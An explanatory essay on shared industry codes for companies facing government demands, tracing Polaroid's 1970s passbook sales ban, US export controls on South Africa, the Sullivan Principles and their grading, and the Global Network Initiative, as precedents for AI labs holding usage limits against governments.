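# Industry codes for companies facing state demands, from apartheid South Africa to frontier AI labs

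## State demands on companies and the codes written to meet them

Governments sometimes ask companies to censor, to spy, or to do business under laws that violate people's rights. Several times since the 1970s, companies have responded with a shared code, in which competing firms set out how each will handle such requests. Two of these codes have a long record. American firms in apartheid South Africa began signing the Sullivan Principles in 1977, and in 2008 a group of companies, campaigners, investors and academics launched the Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose member companies promise to protect their users' free expression and privacy. Since 2023, AI developers have signed joint pledges about safety, and some have set their own limits on what armies and police may do with their models. The two older codes provide most of the long-run evidence on how well several AI labs could hold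 the same limit against a government, especially their own.

### Terms

A *state demand* is any government order, contract term, threat or informal request that a company do, supply or withhold something. For example, police may ask a chatbot provider for a suspect's conversation logs. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* (October 2025) reports that such requests have begun to appear in the United States and Britain.

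A *voluntary code* is a written set of commitments that several companies adopt without being legally required to. One example is the Sullivan Principles, six principles on racial equality in companies' South African operations. The Reverend Leon Sullivan, a director of General Motors, announced in early 1977 that twelve American firms had endorsed them.

Codes differ most in the sort of promise they contain. A *red line* is a use or act that a company says it will refuse, no matter who asks. Polaroid drew one in the 1970s, when it banned sales of its products for the passbooks that black South Africans had to carry. A *process commitment* is a promise about how a company will handle a demand, but not about the outcome. Yahoo, for example, promises in its *Global principles for responding to government requests* to interpret requests for user data narrowly, but it can still comply with them.

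The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has a code that consists mostly of commitments about process. Under its *Implementation Guidelines*, a member insists that officials follow domestic legal procedure and asks for the demand in writing, with its legal basis and the responsible official's name, title and signature. Where the law allows oral demands, the member keeps a record of them. It interprets every demand as narrowly as it can. If a demand looks unlawful or overbroad, the member may ask officials to change it, seek help from human rights bodies, or go to court. GNI does not expect members to go to court every time, and lets them choose cases based on factors such as severity, cost and the chance of winning.

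A firm can therefore hand over a dissident's emails and still keep its promise, if it first did what it could to contest or narrow the order. This promise is much weaker than a promise to refuse, but a company can keep it even in a country where refusal is a crime. If a company has instead drawn a red line and a lawful order crosses it, the company has to break either the law or its promise.

*Assessment* is an outside review of whether a company has kept to the code it signed. For instance, independent assessors examine each GNI member every two years, and GNI's board then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts. *Defection* means breaking a shared code, openly or in secret, or leaving it to do what it forbids. A company would be defecting if it joined a pledge against mass surveillance and then quietly sold a government the software to carry it out. *Pushback* is what a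 government does to weaken a code or punish the firms that follow it, such as blocking a company's service because the company will not take down posts by the government's critics.

### Three kinds of demand

GNI's founders had in mind demands to hand over or suppress information. These tend to arrive as orders about a single account or post. A company can examine, narrow, contest and count such orders, and all the process commitments depend on its ability to do so.

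Operating under an unjust legal order is a different problem. In apartheid South Africa, the law prescribed where people of each race could live and what work many of them could do. An American carmaker took part in that order just by operating there, even if no official asked it for anything, so it had no specific request to interpret narrowly. Sullivan wanted companies to treat their own workers by a different standard from the one around them, with more black managers and with spending on housing, schooling and health outside the plant. He hoped that the code would become "a major contributing factor in the end of apartheid". Schmidt took the opposite view, as the title *One Step--In the Wrong Direction* shows. They disagreed about whether a company that stays on decent terms weakens an unjust system or props it up, a question that does not arise in a dispute over a single takedown order.

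A government may also want a supplier to place no limits of its own on how a product is used. The usual instrument is a *lawful-use clause*, a contract term that lets the government use the product for anything the law permits. Such a clause would hardly matter for most goods, but it matters for AI because the same model can draft letters and sift surveillance records. The clause therefore permits many uses that neither side has thought of yet, and the law that limits those uses may change after the contract is signed.

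The Global Network Initiative (GNI) code is a poor fit for this last kind of demand. It protects users, and *The GNI Principles*, the initiative's founding text, defines a user as an individual who uses a publicly available electronic communications service. People whom an army or police force watches with the help of a purchased model need not be anyone's users in that sense. The nearest provision is in the guidelines, where members promise not to enter voluntary agreements that would require them to limit users' expression or privacy in ways the principles rule out. That might cover some government contracts, though it was plainly written for other situations.

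### Demands that are not legal orders

Many state demands look nothing like a court order. In the 2025 brief, GNI sorts government interventions in AI into five types and follows each through three stages of the industry: infrastructure such as chips and data centres, the development of models, and their deployment. The examples below come from that brief.

| Type | What the government does | Example |
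|---|---|---|
| "Hard" governance | Makes binding laws, regulations and court rulings | China requires developers to embed "core socialist values" in training data |
| "Soft" governance | Promotes non-binding standards and guidelines | Singapore offers voluntary testing tools called AI Verify |
| Investment | Spends public money or steers private money | The United States offers federal sites for data centres in return for purchases of American-made chips |
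| Procurement and use | Sets conditions as a customer | A US order of July 2025 reserves federal contracts for AI systems free of "top-down ideological bias" |
| Diffuse and informal influence | Relies on threats, diplomacy and personal contacts | Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate AI companies over alleged political bias |

The brief also covers many measures that no company would object to, such as grants for small firms. Among informal measures, the Global Network Initiative (GNI) is concerned about what Americans call jawboning, in which officials threaten regulation or withhold a benefit until a company changes its product. GNI judges interventions by a test from international human rights law. A restriction on expression or privacy must rest on a public and precise law (legality), serve one of a few recognised purposes (legitimacy), and go no further than that purpose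 requires (necessity and proportionality). GNI finds legality harder to establish for soft and informal measures than for formal ones, since there may be no law to inspect.

A company can ask for a signature, read an order narrowly or appeal to a judge only if there is an order. If a purchasing official informally tells a supplier that it will get no contract until it drops its restrictions, the supplier has nothing to narrow and perhaps nothing to appeal. It can agree or lose the sale. Guidelines from the Global Network Initiative (GNI) require members to have a policy for governments that put nothing in writing or work through proxies, but leave the content of that policy to each company. For demands that fail the human rights test, *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, a one-page digest for companies, advises them to "challenge, limit, or mitigate compliance" through advocacy,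 dialogue and international forums, but does not list outright refusal.

Informal government influence can also produce a voluntary code. GNI gives the example of the safety commitments that the Biden administration secured from AI companies in 2023. Fifteen companies made them that year and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The next administration went further. On 29 September 2026 President Trump personally signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach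 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Such a code may improve safety, but it is unlikely to limit what the government itself can ask of companies.

### Host states and home states

A *host state* is a foreign country where a company operates. The *home state* is the country where the company is based and whose courts and contracts it depends on most. South Africa was a host state for General Motors, as China was for the American internet companies whose troubles there led to GNI. An American AI lab in a dispute with the Pentagon is dealing with its home state.

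A company can leave a host state. In *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts*, the Global Network Initiative does not dictate when its members should enter or leave a country, but it expects them to study the effects on human rights when they do either. A company that leaves loses the market and its users lose the service, which is why some members say publicly that they can do more for rights by staying. Still, the option to leave limits how much a company must put up with, and a government that wants the company's investment or service has some reason to avoid pushing it out.

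A company cannot leave its home state as easily as it can leave a foreign market. An American lab has most of its staff, its investors and many of its biggest customers in the United States, and nearly all of them would remain within the US government's reach if the lab moved its registered office abroad. GNI asks its members to explain the principles to their home governments and to encourage "direct government-to-government contacts" in support of them. This is sensible advice for an American company under pressure from a foreign government, since its own government is often an ally. When the pressure comes from the US government, the company has no other government of comparable weight to call on.

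A company facing demands from its own democratic government has some protections that a company in a repressive host state can't count on. Courts sometimes rule against the government, and the legislature and press can take the company's side. Even so, evidence from South Africa or China about using exit as leverage applies poorly to a lab's dispute with its own government. Evidence about assessment, and about how signatories behave when a rival abandons the common position, applies better because it depends less on which state makes the demand.

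### Why firms act together, and why it is hard

If one company refuses a demand and its rivals do not, the government turns to a rival, and the company loses the business without preventing the use. A lone refusal can still hurt the government if the product is much better than the alternatives or slow to replace, but that advantage shrinks as competitors catch up. If all the capable suppliers refuse, the government has no substitute. It also finds it harder to punish them, since it can do without one supplier more easily than without an industry. A manager pressed by an official can also point to a commitment that binds competitors too.

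Each firm that refuses a government's demand makes the business more valuable to any firm that accepts it. Once every rival has refused, the last potential supplier can charge almost any price, so the incentive to break a code is strongest when nearly every signatory is following it. Governments often classify surveillance orders and military contracts, so signatories may have no way to see whether a competitor has kept its word, and a firm that suspects the others of cheating has less reason to keep refusing. A government can exploit this by dealing with the members one at a time, offering one a contract and threatening the next.

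Some firms never join. More than four years after the Sullivan Principles began, Schmidt counted 144 signatories among some 350 American companies in South Africa, so more than half had not signed. Other firms may oppose a joint scheme before it exists. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a common standards body for AI. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) relayed reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised President Trump against the idea. The case is only an analogy, because that body was to deal with AI standards rather than government demands. But if the pact were to refuse government requests, a dissenting company would presumably have more to gain by siding with the government.

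### The codes by date

- 1977: the Sullivan Principles, on how American firms in South Africa treat their workers.
- 2008: the GNI Principles, on free expression and privacy when governments make demands of technology companies.
- 2023: the White House voluntary commitments, on the safety and security of AI.
- 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made at a summit in Seoul.
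- September 2026: the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the accord that President Trump signed with six technology companies.
- December 2026: the Dumfries House Principles, a statement of human-centred aims for AI that grew out of a meeting King Charles III convened, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

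## 1970 to 1978: Polaroid's ban on sales for South Africa's passbooks

In October 1970 Polaroid, which made instant cameras and film, announced an end to sales that might help South Africa produce passbooks, the documents the state used to control where black people lived and worked. Polaroid acted alone, seven years before the Sullivan Principles. The ban lasted until November 1977, when it emerged that Polaroid's distributor had been secretly supplying the state.

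### Passbooks and instant photographs

A 1952 law required black South Africans to carry a twenty-page "reference book" at all times. Employers signed it every month, and it recorded tax payments and residence permits, according to The Harvard Crimson's *100 Demonstrate Against Polaroid*. Ramirez's *How Two African-American Employees Exposed Polaroid's Role In Apartheid South Africa* reports that people caught without one faced a heavy fine or up to a month in jail with hard labour, and that the government tightened or relaxed the rules depending on how many workers farms, mines and factories needed. In September 1970, The Press's *Where's Your Pass?* put arrests under the pass laws at 1,900 a day.

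The state had struggled to produce the books. Officials had to register people scattered across the country, the books came out in different versions, and the lamination peeled off (Jelonnek, *Polaroid in Südafrika*, 2019). Polaroid's ID-2 system, on sale from 1966, seemed to solve these problems. One camera took a portrait and a second photographed the person's written details. After 45 seconds the operator could press the two images together and seal them in plastic. Polaroid advertised up to 200 cards an hour. Ramirez writes that the system also made it easy to take one photograph for the passbook and another for a government file.

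It is unclear whether South Africa used the ID-2 for passbooks. The protesters were sure that it did, but Jelonnek looked for a passbook in the system's format and could not find one. Polaroid did admit that officials used its film. The Crimson reported a company figure that Polaroid equipment accounted for 20 per cent of passbook photographs in 1970, while a group of Polaroid employees wrote in 1971 that 10 per cent were on Polaroid film. Much of that film went into other manufacturers' identification cameras. Polaroid therefore had to control film, a cheap product that any photo shop could stock, which is much harder than controlling a machine.

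### The employees' protest

In September 1970 Caroline Hunter, a chemist at Polaroid, and Ken Williams, a company photographer, found out about the company's South African business by accident when they saw a mock-up identity card marked "Department of the Mines, Republic of South Africa" on an office notice board. They spent two weeks reading about the country in libraries, and on 1 October Williams took their findings to an executive. Managers first told him that they did not know whether Polaroid operated there, then that any business there was small.

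Hunter and Williams went public with a group of black colleagues, the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement (1970), which later reprinted many of the company's documents in a pamphlet. At a rally on 8 October, the group demanded that Polaroid leave South Africa completely, state its position on apartheid in both the United States and South Africa, and give its South African profits to the liberation movements. Later that month, it called for a worldwide boycott.

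In a memo defending itself to staff two days before the rally, Polaroid said it had always refused to sell the ID-2 to the South African government for the apartheid programme. It had supplied about 65 systems to its independent distributor, Frank and Hirsch, for resale to industrial firms and to the army and air force. According to Jelonnek, 52 were for firms and 13 for the military. Polaroid also complained that competing suppliers of identification equipment did not share its view, so its refusal had not deprived the state of much. *Workers Protest Polaroid's Policy* (1970) records that Chris Nteta, a black South African who spoke at the rally, answered that Polaroid could not disclaim responsibility for what its distributor did.

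On 21 October the company widened its ban to any product, including film, that might be used "directly or indirectly" in the passbook programme. *Actions at Polaroid* (Contreas, 1971) called this a direct contradiction of the earlier memo. That is a little unfair, because Polaroid had already conceded that passbook photographers used its film. It had disclaimed responsibility for film bought through ordinary commercial channels, and now it accepted some. According to the workers' pamphlet, Polaroid continued selling to the army and air force.

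### The "experiment" of 1971

Polaroid next took out newspaper advertisements saying it did not know whether to leave South Africa. A committee of fourteen employees studied the question, and four people went there for ten days. One of them, Chuck Jones, told the Johannesburg newspaper Post that the team could recommend an immediate end to supplies. He also said that a Soweto resident favoured the "pass camera" because it shortened the humiliation to a few minutes.

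Polaroid decided to stay in South Africa, and in January 1971 it announced an "experiment", to be reviewed after a year. Its distributor, Frank and Hirsch, would stop all sales to the government, a much broader ban than one on sales for passbooks. The distributor would also raise the pay of its black staff and train them for better jobs. Polaroid would spend part of its South African profits on black education, including the schooling of about 500 students, and it invited other American companies to join in.

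Polaroid consulted more than a hundred black South Africans and cited their advice as part of its justification for staying. Margaret Marshall, a former president of the National Union of South African Students, wrote to the Boston Globe that advocating economic withdrawal was a crime in South Africa, with a minimum sentence of five years and a possible death penalty. The people Polaroid consulted could not safely have told it to leave. This is a serious objection to Polaroid's evidence, and it applies to any company that consults people living under a repressive government.

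The plans for pay and promotion had limits too. South Africa's Financial Mail calculated that unskilled African workers at Frank and Hirsch earned three rand a month less than Johannesburg's subsistence estimate for a Soweto family. Black supervisors there had no authority over white staff, and the government intended to keep it that way. Polaroid had praised the distributor for "full equal employment practices", but one of the distributor's directors said no such policy existed or could exist under the law. The magazine viewed the education grants more favourably. The protesting workers dismissed the whole programme as charity and kept up the boycott.

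On 9 February 1971 Polaroid warned employees that they could lose their jobs for publicly supporting the boycott. The next day it suspended Hunter and Clyde Walton, who worked in sales, and it fired both on 24 February, according to *Polaroid Fires Workers* (Rubenzahl, 1971). Jelonnek cites a contemporary report that the company had also forced Williams out. The movement faded after the dismissals, and Polaroid had lost the employees most likely to ask whether its distributor was keeping its promise.

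### How the distributor evaded the ban

The proof came from Indrus Naidoo, an employee of Frank and Hirsch, who arranged for a photocopied delivery note to reach the United States in October 1975. The note covered film for the Bantu Reference Bureau in Pretoria, which administered the passbooks, and its top line was an order for 2,000 units of one type. Naidoo later went into exile. The American Committee on Africa, a campaign group, received his information first, and Robert Lenzner of the Boston Globe then took up the story, as the magazine Southern Africa reported in early 1978.

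Polaroid sent investigators, who confirmed the account. Frank and Hirsch had billed the government through a drugstore in Johannesburg and delivered the goods in unmarked cartons and vehicles. On 21 November 1977 Polaroid cut its business ties with South Africa, becoming the first major American firm to withdraw for political reasons, according to GBH's *Robert Lenzner uncovers the Polaroid scandal in South Africa*. Its managers denied knowing about the sales.

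Polaroid had made the promise, but its distributor, Frank and Hirsch, took the orders and wrote the invoices. Polaroid said in 1970 that it had traced 65 machines to their buyers. Film was harder to trace because a pack for the Reference Bureau was identical to one for a wedding photographer. Frank and Hirsch had agreed in 1971 to stop selling to the state, but it made money each time it broke the agreement. Polaroid also earned from the film, so it had little commercial reason to look closely. No outsider checked the distributor's invoices. The same lack of outside checks can occur when governments get AI models through contractors and cloud firms.

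Polaroid's senior vice president, Thomas Wyman, conceded to a congressional subcommittee in 1971 that buyers could obtain film indirectly for any ID-2 systems already in South Africa. Even after a photocopy documented a breach of the ban, two years passed before the breach became public.

### What the ban achieved

There is no good evidence that the ban made passbooks harder to produce. By Polaroid's own figures, 80 to 90 per cent of the photographs did not depend on its products, and the state continued to get Polaroid film. *Southern Africa* noted that even after the withdrawal, Polaroid had not told its distributors in other countries to stop selling to South Africa. Mait writes in *Polaroid's Experiment in South Africa* that the pass laws stayed in force until 1986. Some black employees and students benefited from the experiment, though Jelonnek describes only isolated improvements. In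 1977 the government banned the black education association that Polaroid had been funding.

The ban had more effect on Polaroid itself. Because the company had publicly ruled out selling film to the government, a single delivery note was enough to discredit its policy, and it left South Africa soon after the evidence came out. Without that promise, a shipment to a government office would probably have attracted little notice. Years of pressure from churches and campaigners also contributed, as did the death of the activist Steve Biko that autumn, which had made ties with South Africa harder to defend. Polaroid had little to lose financially by leaving, since its sales there were below $5 million a year and it had no factory to abandon. A carmaker with a large plant might have reacted differently to the same scandal.

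*The World Is Watching* (2006), a business history article, credits Polaroid's experiment with leading other American firms to question their presence in South Africa, and with inspiring student divestment campaigns and Leon Sullivan's code, the Sullivan Principles. It also concludes that engagement with apartheid proved futile. According to *Southern Africa*, the State Department had recommended Polaroid's approach to the other American companies in South Africa. The Sullivan Principles adopted the experiment's measures on pay and training but did not limit what companies sold to the state.

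### The 1978 export rules and the computer makers

The US government also adopted that limit. It had restricted arms exports to South Africa since 1963, and on 4 November 1977 the UN Security Council made its arms embargo mandatory. On 28 November, a week after Polaroid's withdrawal, President Carter prohibited sales to the South African police and military. In February 1978 the Commerce Department issued rules that, as *United States Restrictions on Exports to South Africa* (1979) explains, banned the export of any commodity, however ordinary, if the exporter "knows or has reason to know" that it was for those forces. The ban also covered re-exports, most technical data, and American parts in foreign-made products.

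A later clarification counted prisons, the Bureau of State Security and highway patrolmen as military or police. Companies also had to stop servicing existing equipment. The Commerce Secretary asked for an exemption for goods already sold, but Brzezinski (1978), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, gave companies only two months to end their service contracts.

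The rules covered far more goods than Polaroid's ban but fewer customers. Conrad (1982) wrote in *U.S. Data Processing Corporations Are Supplying South Africa with the Brains* that most government departments were exempt. The Reference Bureau was a civilian office, so the ban on police and military sales would probably not have stopped the film deliveries that ended Polaroid's policy.

Computers made the distinction between civilian and police customers look especially weak. South Africa's Interior Department kept its population register on two IBM machines, with details of seven million people it classed as white, Asian or "coloured". IBM defended the installation by saying that the pass system for black South Africans ran on a different computer. The British firm ICL had supplied that computer, reportedly after IBM bid for the contract and lost. IBM's defence was accurate but incomplete,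 because a state that assigns rights by race needs a record of everyone's race, including white people's. Conrad also counted at least four American computers, from Burroughs, NCR and Mohawk Data Sciences, at the regional boards that administered permits for black South Africans.

Sales to the police and army could continue by other routes. The rules covered American components but not foreign ones, and most American firms kept up their sales by switching to those, according to a US embassy cable of August 1979. In 1978 nine Control Data disc drives reached the South African police inside a system that ICL had assembled in Britain. Control Data denied responsibility. South Africa's central purchasing board could also hide which department an order was for. Conrad worked for a Quaker research group that opposed these sales, but some of his strongest evidence comes from US government cables.

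An exporter that did not ask who the final user was could plausibly say it had no reason to know, much as Polaroid's managers said of Frank and Hirsch. Outsiders could check very little, because the Commerce Department published only the value, the destination and a general description of each licensed export. Enforcement was harder still because South African law let the government seize goods from private buyers for security purposes. In *U.S. Exports to South Africa*, Butterfield (1982), who wanted looser controls, also thought the rules were unenforceable, because an embassy official could hardly recognise an American part inside a West German aircraft.

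On 1 March 1982 the Reagan administration relaxed the export controls on South Africa. Police and soldiers could generally buy personal computers and other items that did not "contribute significantly" to their work, although an official admitted that the Commerce Department had no criteria for judging this. The department would look favourably on computer sales to most other state agencies unless the buyer would use the computers to enforce apartheid. It removed the remaining police and military controls in May 1994, after South Africa's first all-race elections (Federal Register, 1994).

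## 1977 to 1984: The Sullivan Principles and how companies were graded

The Sullivan Principles of 1977 covered how American companies treated their workers in South Africa, while the export rules of 1978 covered what they could sell to the country's police and army. An outside consulting firm graded the companies that signed the principles and published the results, so there is an unusually full record of what companies did to earn a good grade.

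### Sullivan and General Motors

Leon Sullivan was the pastor of Zion Baptist Church in Philadelphia. In 1962 he and several hundred other clergymen led a consumer boycott that made 300 business owners promise to hire unemployed black workers, according to *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* (Huber, 1984), a report critical of the principles for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In 1964 he founded a job-training programme that spread across the country.

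General Motors had the highest sales of any American company at the time, and campaigners around the consumer advocate Ralph Nader had attacked it for having no black directors. It invited Sullivan to join the board. Levy's *Black Power in the Boardroom* (2019) traces his appointment from company and campaign records. Möckel's *Die Sullivan Principles (1977)* explains that the US stock-market regulator had decided in 1970 that shareholders could bring resolutions on matters of public interest to annual meetings. At Sullivan's first annual meeting, in May 1971, an Episcopal bishop proposed that the company leave South Africa. Sullivan spoke for the proposal, against the rest of the board. The proposal won 1.29 per cent of the shares voted, and for months afterwards other directors apparently turned their backs on him in meetings, according to Seidman's *Monitoring Multinationals* (2003).

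Sullivan gradually moved away from calling for companies to withdraw. When he visited South Africa in 1975, American managers and a few moderate black leaders urged him to ask the companies instead to provide the same working conditions there as at home. In January 1976 he invited the heads of IBM and General Motors and 17 other executives to help him write a code. As a Philadelphia pastor, he probably could not have assembled that group without his seat on General Motors' board.

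The executives insisted that the code must not require them to break South African law. Mobil's president warned that outside interference would invite "government-to-government confrontation" (Webb 2023, *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible*, citing Sullivan's papers). Sullivan accepted their condition. On 1 March 1977 twelve companies signed, including General Motors, Ford, IBM, Mobil, Citibank and Union Carbide.

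### The six principles

The signatories promised:

1. no racial separation in places to eat, wash or work;
2. equal and fair employment practices for everyone;
3. equal pay for equal or comparable work;
4. training to prepare substantial numbers of black and other non-white workers for supervisory, administrative, clerical and technical jobs;
5. more black and other non-white managers and supervisors;
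6. better living conditions for employees outside work, in housing, transport, schooling, recreation and health.

The text does not use the word "apartheid", and Möckel points out that it avoids any mention of rights. It does not cover the vote, the pass laws, or the "job reservation" rules that kept many skilled jobs for white workers. A company could keep every promise while paying taxes to the government and selling the army whatever American export law still allowed. The first version also left out trade unions, apparently because several important companies refused to accept a clause on them.

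Some managers thought even this was risky. In April 1977 Union Carbide reported to Sullivan that it had taken down its whites-only toilet signs everywhere except one women's toilet in its Johannesburg office building, where it had met resistance. The company wanted to keep the signs down and thought the best way was "to be quiet about it".

Sullivan meant the code to grow, and he added to it in what he called amplifications. In 1978 he asked companies for a grievance procedure and a pay system that let people compare one job with another. In 1979 he added union rights and support for changing the laws that kept migrant workers apart from their families. He did not demand that companies work against apartheid law in general until the end of 1984.

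### Why investors wanted grades

In June 1976 police fired on a student demonstration in Soweto, a black township outside Johannesburg, and protests spread across the country. By spring 1977 American students were occupying university buildings to demand that their universities sell their shares in companies operating in South Africa. Harvard and others instead chose "selective investment", keeping shares only in companies that could show they were promoting reform. They needed a standard to identify those companies, and Seidman writes that Sullivan's code, then only weeks old, was the only one they could find. She counts 78 signatories reporting on their progress before the end of 1977.

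Selective investment also matched public opinion. In a February 1985 poll reported in Africa News Service's *Apartheid Under Siege* (1985), 70 per cent of Americans wanted US companies to press for change in South Africa, and only 18 per cent wanted to force them to close their operations there.

The managers who designed the reporting system had planned to keep each company's answers private and publish one combined report. Sullivan had hired Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to compile the reports. Because a combined report couldn't help a university decide which shares to sell, the firm began publishing a grade for each company. Reid Weedon, a senior vice president there, made most of the decisions about how the grading worked, and the signatories paid for the grading.

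### From questionnaire to grade

By the early 1980s a company went through these steps:

1. It wrote to Sullivan to commit itself and paid an annual fee that rose with its worldwide sales. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* (1986) gives a range of $1,200 to $8,400. From 1983 Arthur D. Little would not grade a company that had not paid.
2. It filled in an annual questionnaire of 55 pages and more than 100 questions. Its accountants audited the financial answers.
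3. Arthur D. Little checked the answers against a set of minimum requirements, and a company that missed them failed. One requirement was a wage floor 30 per cent above the local minimum.
4. A company that met the minimum could earn points for doing more, for instance by training and promoting black staff or by spending money on black communities.
5. The company received a grade. Category I meant "making good progress", category II "making progress", and category III that it needed to become more active. Separate categories covered companies that had just signed or had not reported.
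6. It had two and a half weeks to contest the grade. After that, the published list stood until the next year.

Arthur D. Little did not reveal how it measured compliance, so managers had to work out from experience what counted most.

Hallam Pumps is an invented company with 200 workers near Durban. It pays a fee of $3,000. Its canteen is open to everyone and its pay scale is the same for all races, but it has no black managers and refuses to meet the union that many of its workers have joined. The local minimum wage is 200 rand a month, which puts the pay floor at 260 rand. Hallam pays its 20 cleaners 250 rand, so it fails. It then raises their pay to 260 rand, which costs 2,400 rand a year, and adds a small training course. The following year it reaches category II.

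Head office wants Hallam in category I and has tied the local manager's bonus to it. Preparing black staff for management would take years, and white supervisors would object, so the manager writes a cheque for four classrooms at a township school instead. Hallam may well be in category I on the next list, even though it still has no black managers and no union agreement.

### Signatories and their grades

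The list of signatories grew from the original twelve companies to 146 in 1983. It shrank after a purge that year, and by March 1984 The Harvard Crimson counted 119 signatories among 279 American companies in South Africa. Even at its height, the code covered very little of the economy. Schmidt calculated that in 1981 the signatories employed 0.7 per cent of the country's black workers, counting those the state classed as African, "coloured" (of mixed ancestry) or Asian.

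In 1981 Arthur D. Little put 42 per cent of the subsidiaries that answered its questionnaire in the lowest category. According to Neer's *Reforming From Within*, Weedon said that of about 100 companies in the 1983 report, rather less than a third were making good progress and about a third were "getting by". Weedon said the rest "really aren't putting their shoulder to the wheel".

The same reports contain figures on who did which jobs. Schmidt opposed the code, but she took most of her numbers from Arthur D. Little's report for 1981:

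| Group | African share | White share |
|---|---|---|
| All workers in South Africa | 68% | 20% |
| All workers at signatory companies | 47% | 35% |
| Unskilled workers at reporting signatories | 76% | 0.3% |
| Professionals at reporting signatories | 3% | 90% |
| Managers at reporting signatories | 1.5% | 97% |

These figures show how a company could honestly report equal pay and integrated changing rooms. Equal pay for equal work costs little when black and white employees seldom do the same work. A changing room open to everyone in a work area is still used only by white employees if everyone in that area is white. One trade unionist told an international labour conference in 1980 that a company could replace a "Whites Only" sign with one reading "Senior Staff Only".

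Signatories pointed out that black workers were getting larger percentage raises than white workers, but the gap in rand could still widen. In 1979 white workers in South African manufacturing earned 4.3 times as much as Africans. At that ratio, a 13 per cent raise for a white worker earning 430 rand adds 56 rand, while a 20 per cent raise for an African worker earning 100 rand adds 20.

Between 1979 and 1981, the black share of trainees fell from 72 to 42 per cent for supervisory jobs and from 25 to 11 per cent for management. But Seidman reports that over the life of the scheme, the share of supervisory staff classed as black, coloured or Asian rose from 3 per cent in 1977 to 16 per cent in 1993. She also warns that Arthur D. Little never defined "black" in its tables, so a company could improve its figures without promoting any Africans, the group with the fewest rights.

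### Union recognition and the top grades

Until 1979, South African labour law did not count Africans as employees. They could form unions, but those unions could not register or force an employer to bargain, and their members could not legally strike. In 1977 the government appointed a commission under Professor Nic Wiehahn to review the system. After it reported in May 1979, the government opened registered unions to African workers in stages, finishing in 1981. Webb describes the Wiehahn reforms as an attempt to contain black unions and foreign criticism, though workers soon used them to demand more.

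Sullivan's amplification on unions followed four months after the Wiehahn report. In the 1981 report, 99 per cent of the reporting units said they supported their employees' right to join a union, registered or not. But Webb found that three years after the Wiehahn report only nine American companies had formal recognition agreements with unions representing black workers, while 31 companies held the top grade in 1982. At least 22 of those 31 therefore had no such agreement.

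Colgate-Palmolive had a top grade. In 1980 the Chemical Workers' Industrial Union asked it to negotiate, but the company refused even to meet. Chris Bonner, a union organiser, wrote to Sullivan that Colgate was ignoring his principles. Managers offered the workers a free burial scheme, and the workers replied that they wanted what they were asking for "now, not when we're dead". The union called a national boycott of Colgate's soap and toothpaste, handed out more than 15,000 posters and stickers, and voted to strike. Colgate signed a recognition agreement in August 1981, after sixteen months.

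BorgWarner had the opposite experience. In 1980 it agreed to negotiate with a union at its plant, and the union won raises that more than doubled the minimum monthly wage. That October, Arthur D. Little put the company in category III. BorgWarner may well have deserved that grade for failures under other principles, but the two grades did not show investors which company bargained with its workers.

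Union organisers disagreed about whether the code helped them. Bonner told Webb that it gave her a concrete standard to hold Colgate to, and another organiser recalled that workers at signatory companies seemed to fare better than those at South African companies. Seidman found that signatories were no more likely than other multinationals to let union stewards move freely around a plant, and no less likely to call the police during a strike. She writes that black union activists who were asked about the Sullivan Principles in the mid-1980s usually answered "The what?" Webb's witnesses were speaking some forty years later, and Bonner had been looking for any way to put pressure on a multinational. Most likely the code helped the few organisers who knew how to use it against a company's American head office, and most workers never noticed it.

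The European Community dealt with unions sooner. In September 1977, well before the Wiehahn report, its member governments adopted a code for European companies in South Africa that began with employees' freedom to choose their own union. Companies were to report to their home governments each year. The European code was stronger on unions, but it had no counterpart to Weedon's grades, so investors had no easy way to compare companies. According to a catalogue entry in the archival directory SNAC, Sullivan's was the only code for companies in South Africa that required an independent evaluation of each company every year.

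### Why companies paid for classrooms

Arthur D. Little did no research of its own in South Africa and did not ask unions, employees or recipients of company donations for their views. Auditors confirmed some payroll data, but companies supplied their own figures for job openings, trainees and black employees. Seidman notes that community spending was the only part of the code for which the graders relied entirely on verified data. An accountant can check a payment to a school much more easily than whether a foreman passes over black candidates.

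Community spending also seemed to weigh heavily in the grade. Seidman found that within five years, managers had learned that spending money in black communities was the surest way to raise their company's grade. Many head offices tied local managers' bonuses to it. By her account, signatories were competing by the mid-1980s to pay for classrooms and ambulances, while their efforts at desegregation and promotion had dwindled. Nobody measured whether the money helped. Some executives had objected at the start that adopting a township school made little sense when so many of their black employees resented what the government allowed such schools to teach.

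Sal Marzullo, the Mobil executive who chaired the signatories' committee, shared part of this criticism. He called the questionnaire "a shotgun approach" in which each company tried to collect as many points as it could, and he wanted points for qualified teachers as well as new buildings.

Huber reports that signatories spent $22.4 million in 1983 on education, training, small businesses, health and housing, and had adopted more than 200 schools. Seidman puts spending on much the same purposes at just over $15 million for the whole period from 1977 to mid-1985. Either the two figures must cover different things or one of them is wrong.

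### What companies said for and against the scheme

Companies that defended the code pointed to results inside the factory. By 1983 all but one of the reporting signatories had desegregated, and all had common medical, pension and insurance plans. One employee wrote to Sullivan that black workers saw the principles as "a ray of sunshine". The Harvard Crimson (1985) reported Weedon's argument that an investor who sold its shares would "have no leverage". He also cited a court victory that made it easier for black South Africans to live near their work, won with help from a legal aid centre that many signatories funded. The court case is a better argument than the classrooms because it changed how the state could apply its own rules. Weedon was not neutral, though, since the companies he graded paid his firm.

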